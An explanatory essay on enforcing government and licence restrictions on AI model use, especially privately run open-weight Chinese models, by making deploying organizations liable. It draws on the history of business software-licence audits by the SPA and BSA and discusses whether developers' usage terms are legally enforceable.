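# Enforcing limits on AI model use by making organizations liable

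## The problem of restricting models that can be run in private

Governments and AI developers increasingly forbid organizations from using certain AI models, or allow their use only with approval. A model under such a rule is a *restricted model*, whether the rule comes from a law, a contract or a licence. Some restricted models exist only on a provider's servers, where the provider can block users. Others are files that anyone can download and that a company can run on its own machines without outsiders noticing. Software publishers had a similar problem when businesses copied their programs, and they dealt with it largely by holding the businesses liable.

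Suppose an engineering firm has signed a government contract that forbids it to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. One of its engineers finds the approved model too expensive, downloads a DeepSeek model from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and installs it on the firm's own servers. Colleagues start using it to write code. Prompts and answers stay inside the firm's network, so DeepSeek receives no requests or payment, and the government customer sees only the finished work. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, a July 2026 news report from Tom's Hardware, describes a more extreme case, in which a company can run a model in an air-gapped data centre, one with no connection to outside networks. This limits regulators' ability to learn what is running there.

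### Open-weight and hosted models

The engineer could do this because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. A model whose developer has published its weights is called an *open-weight model*, and anyone can download it and run it privately. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) observes that anyone who has a weight file can copy it and keep it forever, and that the vendor gives up control once it releases the file.

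A *hosted model* stays on a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can log what each account does and can refuse service. By June 2026, Anthropic was keeping customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and one other model, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Joe Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

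Many companies that use open-weight models fall between the two cases because they run the model on somebody else's computers. Airbnb, for example, uses adapted versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the servers of US service providers, and one of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. These details come from a congressional investigation reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The investigation also found that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. An investigator who tried to trace their use through the developer's records would therefore find no invoice or customer account, although the hosting company might have useful records.

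Chinese regulators draw much the same distinction. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which explained that foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website or app, but that the controls would apply when a company transfers the model itself or deploys it on servers abroad.

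### Three kinds of restriction

*Bans by origin* forbid models from particular countries or developers. In the United States such bans have so far been narrow. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, including an order in the December 2025 defence bill to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models existed as of 28 July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not carried out a much-discussed plan to add more developers of these models to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. A listing limits what a company can buy from American suppliers but does not ban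 the use of its models. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its live operations.

*Approval requirements* apply to very capable models, whoever made them. The order to Anthropic was one such requirement. Khawam describes it as a notice that the company needed a licence to export the two models to any foreign person. The US government also runs a safety review for new models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models. Approval in the United States therefore mainly affects hosted models, which are easier to switch off. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory, extend it to open-weight models, and ban any model that fails.

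*Developer's terms* are conditions that a developer sets on the use of its model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Meta's licence for its Llama models also restricts some commercial use. The developer, a private company, has to find any breach of these terms and pursue it at its own expense.

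### Detection and liability

An enforcer can try *technical detection*, which means looking for direct evidence of a restricted model's use in network traffic, software scans, the model's outputs or the hardware it runs on. At the engineering firm above, the enforcer might spot the download in a traffic log or recognize the file on a disk. Both are harder once a company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the company's own data), quantized it (stored its parameters less precisely to save memory) or distilled it (trained a second model on its outputs), all of which are ordinary engineering practices. Tom's Hardware notes that after enough of these changes, it becomes difficult to say where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins.

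MacCarthy argues that a ban on open-weight models could be enforced, contrary to the common view. To get and run a dangerous model, MacCarthy says, people need a platform such as Hugging Face or the servers of a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. This is a good argument about future downloads and about models too large for a company's own hardware, but it is weaker for copies that companies already hold. Tom's Hardware also points out that the files circulate on independent torrents, which have no single operator who could be ordered to remove them. MacCarthy also argues that outlawing a model would make it unattractive to ordinary companies even where they could still get it. This could work without blocking access, as long as the companies have something to lose.

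*Organizational liability* relies on that fear of loss. It makes a company or other body legally responsible for what is done in its work, including by its employees. The enforcer only needs to discover some violations, through people and records, and make them expensive enough that other companies take care, so it does not have to watch every server. In the example, outsiders may not be able to see that the DeepSeek model is being used, but the engineer and the colleagues who use it know, and there are probably messages and installation records too.

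The duty would usually fall on the *deployer*, the organization that uses a model in its own work or products, rather than the developer that made it. For example, Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that US officials drafted an executive order to hold US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models that they host. Such a rule would largely avoid the problem of detecting use in advance, since a breach would prompt an investigation. It would not penalize a company that used such a model for years without a breach.

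### The legal terms

Three legal distinctions determine how much an enforcer has to prove, and against whom.

*Employer liability*, or vicarious liability, means that an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs. This applies even if the employer didn't order the act, and a ban in the staff handbook is usually no defence if the employee was doing the employer's work at the time. The engineering firm could therefore be liable for the DeepSeek installation even if no manager knew of it. It would not ordinarily be liable if the engineer ran the same model at home for a hobby. If the firm itself promised a customer not to use a model, the case is simpler because the firm has broken its own promise.

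*Strict liability* requires proof only that the forbidden thing happened. *Fault-based liability* also requires proof that the company knew what was happening or was careless. The choice matters for AI because a business may use a restricted model without realizing it. TechRepublic warns that companies can encounter fine-tuned Chinese models inside other vendors' software. Under strict liability, the buyer of such software is liable even if it didn't know. That is hard on a buyer who was deceived, but it gives every buyer a reason to question suppliers. If companies are liable only for what they actually know, they can protect themselves by not asking. Legislators often deal with this by treating reckless or deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

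*Civil penalties* are mostly money, and a regulator, customer or competitor may be able to seek them. The claimant normally has to show that the violation more likely than not took place. *Criminal penalties* include imprisonment for individuals and fines for companies, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court accepted that Congress may hold a corporation criminally responsible for what its agents do in their work. The standard of proof may decide a case about hidden use of a model, because one former employee's testimony and some suggestive server records might be enough to win a civil claim but not for a conviction.

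US export control law, which the order to Anthropic falls under, combines these distinctions. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, but a criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation.

### Business use of Chinese models in 2026

This problem matters because many companies want the models that governments are inclined to forbid, as became clear during 2026. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, moved much of a day's routine work to Kimi K3 within days of its launch. The main attraction is price. Tom's Hardware reported that a million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) cost $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Coinbase's chief executive said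 that running Chinese models had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half.

The most recent usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and companies a single connection to models from dozens of laboratories. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of the service's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six of the nine most used models in the week ending 22 November were Chinese, and that those six handled about 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%.

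These are shares of traffic on one routing service, OpenRouter, which cautions that it "isn't the whole market". Its customers are spread across the world and include individuals as well as businesses. Counting tokens also gives great weight to automated agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and in October their average request was about 24 times as long as a human user's. The ranking reverses when measured by spending, nearly three-quarters of which still goes to closed models. The figures also omit models that companies run on their own servers, which is the use that is hardest to police.

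Morning Consult surveyed 400 decision-makers at US companies in September 2026 for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Chinese models accounted for 89% of the companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone for 61%, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Open models are the smaller part of the market, however. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of all the AI spending that Menlo counted. The survey also gives some reason to think that wholly private use is less common than the opening example might suggest. Only 10% of AI developers trained models further for their own purposes, and 91% of those relied on outside partners, who are potential witnesses.

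Another measure is the number of adapted versions. In *Two Loops* (2026), Ngor Luong, an analyst at a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face as of March. Some may have no users, but the count gives an idea of how many differently named files an enforcer might have to recognize.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was "hard to track". They compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set aside about $5 billion to remove. They wrote that a model can pass into other products under a new name, and that tracing the results is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. The committees did not say that copies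 are impossible to recall, but *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight AI, states that models "cannot be recalled" once released.

### The comparison with software licences

If nobody can recall the copies of a model, enforcement has to act on the organizations that use them. Software publishers faced this problem decades ago, and their response is the obvious precedent, though it may be a misleading one. A publisher lost a sale when a business copied its program, so it had a motive to look for copies, and it had a legal right to sue over them. Alibaba gives Qwen away, partly to draw customers to its cloud service, as Sharma explains. If a government bans Qwen, Alibaba has no reason to help find companies that keep using it, so somebody else will have to find them. It therefore matters which features made liability workable for software licences, and whether AI shares them.

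## How software publishers enforced licences against businesses

Software publishers turned to liability after trying to block copying by technical means. In the early 1980s, many programs for personal computers came with copy protection meant to stop customers from duplicating the disk. Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the spreadsheet VisiCalc, discussed its problems in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded group interview with industry veterans. He said that one early scheme ruined some disks that customers had paid for, that protected programs were expensive to support, and that sales rose when publishers removed the protection. Once publishers gave up copy protection, any office could copy a program, and they needed another way to make businesses pay.

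### The audit programme from 1988

Ken Wasch, a lawyer from the US Department of Energy, founded the Software Publishers Association (SPA) in 1984. By Wasch's account, the SPA did almost nothing about copying for four years except give interviews, run a few advertisements and open a hotline that hardly anyone called. Wasch offered publishers an association that would sue, whereas an older trade association, ADAPSO, had once found a definite violation and decided not to sue because the violator was a major customer of some of ADAPSO's other members.

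The SPA's first case, in 1988, was against the car rental company Hertz. After a report about Hertz's offices in Oklahoma City, Wasch wrote to the company's general counsel and asked for an immediate audit of every computer. Hertz agreed because it expected the publishers to sue if it refused. It sent 40 to 50 employees in teams to check about 500 machines overnight. Hertz was to pay the retail price of each unlicensed copy. At two in the morning the general counsel offered $70,000 to stop counting. Wasch refused, and Hertz settled for about $30,000 because 96% of the software was legal.

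Within a few years this had become routine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Record Number of Software Pirates Hooked in 1992* (1993) reported that the SPA took action against 747 organizations in 1992, with 218 audits and lawsuits, and collected $3.9 million. In 2004, Wasch remembered a peak of about $3.5 million a year and expected only $1.2 million that year, from 200 cases. Wasch attributed the decline to compliance by large firms. The SPA no longer heard about big American companies with a lot of unlicensed software, Wasch said, and a typical report concerned a graphics department with a few extra copies of an Adobe program. Wasch ran the programme and had every reason to think it had worked. The falling income is consistent with that account, but also with the programme losing its best cases to a competitor.

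The Software Publishers Association (SPA) had a competitor in the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which Microsoft, Lotus, WordPerfect, Aldus and Ashton-Tate had set up in 1988 to fight copying abroad. The SPA made money on its American audits, and members that belonged to both groups pressed it to share, so it gave the BSA more than $1 million. The BSA later pursued American businesses as well and outgrew the SPA, which became the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). ABA Journal's *Computer Cops on the Case* reported that the BSA took in $12 million in US settlements in one year and claimed to have as many as 500 active investigations at a time.

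The BSA still runs the programme. In its tax return for the year to September 2024, it reported about 14,500 leads from the public, about 3,200 actions against businesses that used unlicensed software, and $10.2 million in settlements, which made up a little over a third of its revenue.

### One case from tip to settlement

BSA cases usually began with a tip from a current or former employee. Sprague and Fish (2005), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, a guide for lawyers, write that before the BSA approached a company, it took a detailed statement from the informant and checked whether the company had bought the software and registered licences with the publisher. Publishers could also start a case by pointing out that a customer had suspiciously fewer licences than employees, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects*, which accompanied an Associated Press investigation.

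A law firm then wrote to the company on the BSA's behalf. It named the programs in question, mentioned the penalties, and offered to settle out of court if the company carried out a *self-audit*, an inventory of its own systems that an accused organization makes and hands to the enforcer. The lawyers told the company to preserve the installed software as evidence and not to buy anything from the programs' publishers in the meantime, which prevented it from quietly acquiring the licences it lacked. In a British case described in PC Pro's *The BSA's "nauseating" anti-piracy tactics*, a 15-employee company had 21 days to complete the audit and had to find receipts up to seven years old.

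The letter itself did not oblige anyone to do this, and Rob Scott, a lawyer who defended companies against the BSA, told AP that targets had no legal duty to cooperate. But Sprague and Fish note that most software licences by then contained an audit clause, in which the customer agreed to be audited and sometimes to pay for the audit. The BSA could also ask a court to authorize a raid. It rarely did so in the United States, where its enforcement director said it reserved raids for companies that might destroy evidence. Raids were common elsewhere. Out-Law's *BSA wins €4 million in unlicensed software fines* reports that courts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa authorized 1,372 in a single year.

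Most companies counted their installed copies, and the BSA's lawyers compared the number for each program with the number of copies the company could prove it had bought. A company with 40 copies of WordPerfect and receipts for 20 was 20 copies short. The BSA treated any copy without a receipt as pirated, however old it was. It did not accept the original box or a certificate of authenticity as proof of purchase, since these could have come from an illegitimate seller. Sprague and Fish write that most companies did not keep proofs of purchase, and that the BSA often made them pay for software they had bought legally.

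The BSA then generally demanded at least twice the retail price of the missing copies, whereas the SPA had asked Hertz for the retail price. The BSA also priced bundled programs separately. Redmond Channel Partner's *Software Piracy Fight Makes Enemies*, the full version of the AP investigation, gives the example of Microsoft Office, which cost about $300 as a package but more than $1,000 as separate programs such as Word and Excel. At those prices, a company with 20 extra copies of Office would have saved about $6,000 by copying them and would face a demand of more than $40,000.

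The two sides then bargained over the amount and whether the BSA could publicize the case. The company also had to buy licences for the software it wanted to keep. One British architecture firm paid £15,000 in damages and another £18,000 to correct its licensing. The BSA kept the damages and used them to fund its operations. It usually sent the details to the local press as a warning to others, unless the company had negotiated confidentiality. On one day in October 2004, which it called "$2 Million Tuesday", the BSA announced settlements with 25 companies.

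### Why businesses settled

American copyright law made a trial very risky for the business. The BSA had to prove that its member owned the copyright and that the business had unauthorized copies. Copyright infringement carries strict liability, so what the managers knew affected only the size of the award.

The BSA did not have to prove how much money the publisher had lost, because it could ask for *statutory damages*, which are sums fixed by law for each violation. Sprague and Fish give the range as $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These amounts apply to each copyrighted work, not each copy, so 40 unlicensed copies of one program count once. A business that had copied five programs could owe between $3,750 and $150,000, or up to $750,000 if a court found the infringement wilful. The court could also add the publisher's legal fees. Sprague and Fish say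 most settlements were far below these limits.

The BSA also had reasons to settle. The businesses it accused were its members' customers, and a settlement kept them as customers while bringing in money. Lawsuits were expensive, and winning one didn't guarantee payment. In 15 years the SPA took one case to trial and won, but the defendant went bankrupt and paid nothing.

The threat of a lawsuit was weaker than the BSA's letters suggested. The letters warned of damages for flagrant infringement, but the BSA told PC Pro that it had not pursued a single court case in Britain in the previous five years. Tom Adolph, another defence lawyer, advised American companies to have their own lawyers run the audit, so that attorney-client privilege might protect the findings. He thought the BSA was then unlikely to sue. Scott, who had by then handled more than 250 of these cases, said in TorrentFreak's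 *BSA Pays Disgruntled Employees to Rat on 'Pirating' Bosses* that the BSA typically demanded three times the licence fee and that companies with a proper defence settled for much less. Businesses that could afford such advice had a considerable advantage.

### Small businesses and the Associated Press findings

Michael Gaertner ran a 10-person architecture firm in Galveston, Texas. Some employees could not open certain files with the firm's drafting software, so they installed other programs, against company rules. Gaertner had also lost receipts for software the firm had bought. The BSA demanded $67,000, most of a year's profit, and settling eventually cost the firm $40,000. Gaertner blamed "a lack of knowledge and sloppy record-keeping".

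Bergstein (2007), who reported the story for AP, found that this was a typical target. The BSA collected $13 million in settlements from North American companies in 2006, almost 90% of it from small businesses. BSA leaders said they concentrated on small businesses because unlicensed software was rampant there. Critics said small businesses paid because they had no licensing staff or lawyers to help them avoid trouble.

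Both views have some support. Oscar Schachter, a lawyer who advised small companies in the early 1990s, told the Computer History Museum that a number of them had one copy each of Word, WordPerfect and a spreadsheet, which everyone in the office used. Wasch said that large companies were by then mostly compliant. But some of the violations AP described were minor or accidental. MediaLab Ventures, a Florida company, paid $125,000 after an audit in which 12% of its software was out of compliance, much of it unused. Mediaport Entertainment in Salt Lake City had two unlicensed copies of Microsoft software with a retail value of $6,500, and the BSA pressed for $16,500. Such cases cast doubt on the claim by the BSA's enforcement director that it was always choosing the worst offenders. A small firm that does not know it is breaking a rule cannot respond to the risk of a penalty, so fining it does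 little to deter others in the same position.

Some companies that paid also turned against the publishers. After a BSA raid and a $90,000 settlement, the guitar-string maker Ernie Ball replaced its Microsoft software with open-source programs. Gaertner planned to do something similar.

### Advertised rewards and actual payments

The trade associations depended on tips, so they began to pay for them, the SIIA in 2003 and the BSA in 2005. The BSA first advertised rewards of up to $50,000 and raised the limit to $200,000 in 2006. In July 2007 it raised the limit to $1 million, at first for reports made between July and October, according to Qualters (2007), *Anti-Piracy Program Offers $1M Bounty To Whistleblowers*.

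Informants had almost no chance of getting $1 million. Under the BSA's reward guidelines, the maximum applies only if the company pays more than $15 million, and the BSA's largest case at the time of the AP story had brought in $3.5 million. For a settlement between $15,000 and $100,000, which would include Gaertner's, the informant can receive at most $5,000. The BSA alone decides whether to pay, and it pays nothing if the dispute leads to a lawsuit.

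The rewards the BSA actually paid were small. The first three recipients shared $15,500, when the programme had received more than 2,000 tips (Internet News' *BSA Awards Software Piracy Bounties*). Gaither's *Strapped for cash?* reports total payments of $40,000 in 2006, $23,000 in 2007 and $136,100 in 2008. The 2008 total went to 42 people, or about $3,200 each. The 2006 total was about 0.3% of what the BSA collected from North American companies that year. The SIIA paid 24 informants a total of $127,000 in 2009, a record for the SIIA, or about $5,300 each (Internet News' *SIIA Ups the Ante on Payouts to Piracy Snitches*).

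The advertised $1 million may have been more useful to the BSA as publicity than as an incentive. Its enforcement director said that the offer brought in more leads, but that about half of all informants did not want money. In Britain, the BSA said that only a quarter of cases involved payments to informants. Anger at an employer was often enough to make someone report, and the first three recipients had all left their jobs by the time they did so.

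Rewards can also encourage an employee to report a problem instead of fixing it. The BSA tried to prevent this by refusing to pay anyone who had installed the unlicensed software, unless a supervisor had ordered them to. But an IT manager who noticed other people's unlicensed copies could still say nothing to the company and claim a reward later.

### The figures for unlicensed software

For years the BSA has published estimates of how much of the software on personal computers is unlicensed. If its audits had a large effect, one might expect to see it there. From 2003 the market research firm IDC produced the estimates. BSA's *Methodology* explains how IDC arrived at those for 2017. Nobody counted unlicensed copies directly. IDC estimated how many programs people had installed, estimated how many they had acquired legally, and treated the difference as unlicensed:

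Unlicensed rate = (programs installed − programs legally acquired) ÷ programs installed

IDC calculated the number of programs installed by multiplying the number of computers that received software in the year by the average number of programs on each. It called this average the software load and estimated it from surveys. It calculated the number legally acquired by dividing the value of the software market by an average price.

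The estimated unlicensed rate depends heavily on the software load, the average number of programs per computer. Suppose a country has a million computers with an assumed load of five programs each, and people there acquired four million programs legally. The estimated unlicensed rate is 20%. If the load is actually 4.5 programs, the rate is about 11%.

*Software Infringement Rate Decreasing*, a short post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the BSA's early figures, and the AP story gives those for 2003 and 2006. The later figures come from TorrentFreak's *Hundreds of Paid Informants Help to Rat Out Software Pirates* and BSA (2018). Two sources cite the same survey differently for the United States in 2017: the software company Revenera gives 15% and TorrentFreak (2018) gives 16%.

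| Year | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | – | 49% |
| 2002 | 23% | 39% |
| 2003 | 22% | – |
| 2006 | 21% | 35% |
| 2011 | 19% | – |
| 2013 | 18% | – |
| 2017 | 15% or 16% | 37% |

The American software piracy rate had been above 30% at some point in the 1990s, according to the AP story, so it roughly halved in about two decades. Most of the fall came before 2003. The rate then hardly moved for several years, which the BSA's critics took as evidence that fining small businesses had stopped working.

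Part of that slowdown may come from a change in how the figures were produced. Ivan Png, an economist at the National University of Singapore, examined the BSA's national rates from 1997 to 2007 in *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*. In 2003, IDC took over as the BSA's consultant, and the BSA widened the survey from business applications and utilities to all software for personal computers, including operating systems. Png compared each country with itself over time and found that rates fell by 2.0 percentage points a year before the change but by only 1.1 points a year after it. They also jumped by about 1.7 points between 2002 and 2003. If the earlier trend had continued, the average national rate in 2007 would have been about 45%, but the BSA's published figure was just over 55%. Png did not test the United States separately, but its rate levelled off at the same time.

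The figures for countries that IDC did not survey are even weaker. Png tested whether IDC had estimated the software load or the number of computers in those countries from national income, and the results suggested that it had. Many academic studies have used the BSA's rates and concluded that income is the main cause of differences in piracy. If the consultants had already built income into the rates, those studies would exaggerate its effect.

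The published number could rest on an assumption even in a rich country. Geist (2009) questioned IDC about its Canadian figure for that year and concluded from the reply that it was a guess. IDC said that software loads in rich markets were stable from year to year and that it studied Canada regularly by confidential methods. The Economist also complained of guesswork and unrepresentative samples, and IDC's chief research officer replied that analysts in more than 50 countries supplied the basic data (Computerwoche). Outsiders could not settle the matter without access to the data, which Png also asked for.

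The audits are also hard to judge from the published rates, because those rates combine home and business computers and the BSA audited only businesses. A rise in copying at home could hide a fall in offices, or the reverse.

### Other explanations for the decline

Several other changes would have reduced unlicensed use without audits. One was bundling. Wasch believed that by 2004 less than 20% of the software in American companies was unlicensed, partly because the main applications came with the machines. Price also mattered. A participant in the Computer History Museum interview thought companies paid $495 for the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 because it was worth that much to them.

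Technology made copying harder again in the 2000s. Online activation, which Microsoft introduced widely with Windows XP and Office XP in 2001, makes a program stop working unless it registers with the publisher. With subscriptions, the publisher can cut off a customer who stops paying. The BSA's study for 2007 excluded software sold as a service (BSA), but its study for 2017 included services that could replace installed programs. A business that replaced a copied program with a subscription would therefore help lower the 2017 rate.

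The BSA counts free software as legal, so installing it lowers the rate of unlicensed software even if no unlicensed program is removed. If one of the five programs on a computer is unlicensed, the rate is 20%. If the owner adds a free program, the rate drops to about 17%.

Most of the American decline came before 2003, when activation was new and few businesses rented software by subscription. Publishers of business programs had also dropped most of their copy protection, so copying was technically easy. Audits, bundling, prices and changing attitudes are therefore likelier causes of the early decline. The decline after 2006 is harder to attribute to audits, since they had been going on for years and the new influences were subscriptions and free software.

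People who worked in enforcement gave broadly consistent accounts. Bob Kruger, who directed enforcement at the BSA from 1993 to 2005, said the BSA used to find organizations that were trying to get away with something, but later disputes were more often about negligence. Wasch thought some publishers' sales in the mid-1990s came from companies that bought licences out of fear. A BSA spokesman partly credited paid informants for the fall in the Czech Republic's rate from 37% to 34% between 2011 and 2013. However, the rate also fell in most other Western countries, and all three men worked for the enforcers.

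Managers gave legal risk some weight. In BSA's 2018 survey, summarized in *Software Management*, 43% of chief information officers named less risk of legal trouble as a top benefit of compliance, compared with 54% for better security and 19% for less disruption from audits. The BSA was then promoting compliance as protection against malicious software, so its survey is not neutral on the benefits of compliance. The survey also found that 54% of the information officers had a written policy on licensed software, but only 35% of workers knew of one.

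A causal study would have to compare businesses at greater risk of an audit with similar businesses at lower risk. The BSA's campaigns might have made this possible. It ran advertisements and 30-day amnesties in selected cities, so a researcher could have compared licence sales there with sales in cities it had not yet reached. Neither the BSA nor the critics AP interviewed cited such a comparison, and the national rates are no substitute for one. The threat of audits probably helped to make large American companies buy licences in the 1990s, but these figures don't show how much of the decline it caused.

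### Lawsuits against individual file-sharers

The software publishers rarely pursued people who copied software at home. Wasch said the SPA could not make money on copied games because that would have meant pursuing individuals in their homes, which it was never prepared to do. Another participant in the interview remembered one exception, a lawsuit against a 15-year-old boy in San Francisco. It ended in a settlement, and the boy's mother made him write a note.

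The Recording Industry Association of America took the opposite course. In September 2003 it began suing people who shared songs over the internet, and it had targeted more than 30,000 people by December 2008, when it announced an end to the mass lawsuits. Most cases ended in settlements of a few thousand dollars. Bricklin, who had served on the SPA's board, had compared the software and music industries during the earlier dispute over the file-sharing service Napster. In O'Reilly's *Example from Another Industry*, Bricklin called the software campaign effective and the record companies heavy-handed.

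At first the lawsuits appeared to work. The Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 18% by early 2004. This was a telephone survey, so some people may have become less willing to admit to downloading.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006) by tracking what people actually shared. They found that users shared less after the legal threats, and that those who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few. But plenty of music remained available on the networks.

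Adermon and Liang studied a Swedish law of April 2009 that made it easier for copyright holders to identify file-sharers. In *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), they estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effect faded quickly, which they attributed to few convictions and slow courts. So the threat of legal action can change individuals' behaviour, at least for a while, if they believe it will be carried out.

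Part of the lasting difference is that a publisher gains from each firm that complies, whatever other firms do. When an accounting firm buys ten licences, the publisher has ten sales. But when one person stops sharing a song, other users can usually get it from someone else. The record companies also had no equivalent of the office informant or the purchase ledger, so they had to find people one at a time through their internet connections, and each household could pay only a small settlement.

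### What made enforcement against businesses workable

The audits depended on a combination of conditions, some legal and some practical:

- The enforcer had a motive and a right to act, and the settlements covered the cost of finding more cases.
- The defendants had money, a fixed address and a business to protect, in a country whose courts would enforce a judgment. Wasch considered it a mistake to have spent $250,000 on a few pirates in Malaysia, because hundreds more were ready to take their place.
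- Several people inside each company knew what was on its computers. At least one of them was often willing to talk, sometimes for money and sometimes out of anger.
- Anyone could recognize the product and count it. A copy of WordPerfect was the same program on every machine, and the company either had a receipt for it or did not.
- The law fixed penalties far above the price of a licence, without requiring proof of intent or loss. Many companies therefore chose to settle even when they had a reasonable excuse.
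- A company could put things right without giving up the software. It bought the missing licences, usually at a price it could afford, and its employees carried on using the same programs.
- Senior managers gained little from the copying. Burt Grad, who had worked in the older mainframe software business, recalled that people copied programs at lower levels to save money in a department's budget, and that once the matter reached someone high enough in the company, that person almost always had it fixed.

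## Whether AI developers can enforce model licences the same way

An AI developer writes the licence and knows its own model best, but it is probably in a weaker position to enforce that licence than the software publishers behind the BSA were. Those publishers had a clear copyright, could ask for statutory damages, and lost a sale whenever a business copied a program. An AI developer probably has no copyright in its model, and so can't ask for statutory damages. If it gives the model away, it may not lose any sales.

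### What developers forbid

Many developers publish an *acceptable use policy*, a binding list of forbidden uses in a model's licence or a provider's terms of service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models. The number partly reflects differences in wording, because Klyman counted two restrictions as the same only if they were worded almost identically. Still, the policies differed a good deal. Anthropic's contained 69 restrictions and OpenAI's 46, and 26 of the 30 policies explicitly banned disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons.

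Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce these policies. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many violations a developer finds or how it responds. Some developers use the policies to keep out competitors or whole industries, which serves a commercial purpose more than a safety one.

Many models have licences that don't restrict how people use them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face had a licence that restricts use, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Alibaba's Qwen is a prominent model family with an ordinary open-source licence, so a company that uses Qwen against its own government's rules is probably not breaking any of Alibaba's.

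### The argument that the terms are a mirage

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American courts would enforce most of these terms. They note that copying software without the owner's permission is illegal, so a customer who breaks a licence's conditions can become an infringer. But this gives the owner no power over material that copyright doesn't cover.

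Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without creative control by a human, and the same reasoning may apply to weights. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, such as procedures and methods of operation. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because software translates object code from a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

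Developers have even less claim to a model's outputs. The human authorship rule applies directly to outputs, and most developers sign over to the user any rights they might have in them. Copyright may well cover the small program that runs a model, but users can replace it with another. A developer could also argue that its weights contain copyrighted training data, but most of that data belongs to other people, some of whom are suing AI companies on the same theory.

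A developer without a copyright would have to rely on contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Federal copyright law overrides, or *pre-empts*, state claims that amount to copyright under another name, even in some cases where the material has no copyright protection. Courts disagree about when a contract claim is pre-empted. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, held that a claim based on a simple two-party contract is not, and many courts follow it. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law pre-empted its claim because the claim was really about controlling copying.

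Henderson and Lemley consider that case almost identical to a developer's attempt to stop a rival from training on its model's outputs. They expect bans on competition to fare worst in court. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance because they concern what the model is used for. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy more than it controls copying.

Even a developer that won might recover little. Statutory damages are a remedy for copyright infringement, so a developer suing for breach of contract normally has to prove what it lost. Suppose a clinic uses a free model to give medical advice, which the licence forbids. The developer would have charged the clinic nothing for the model, so it would find it hard to prove a loss.

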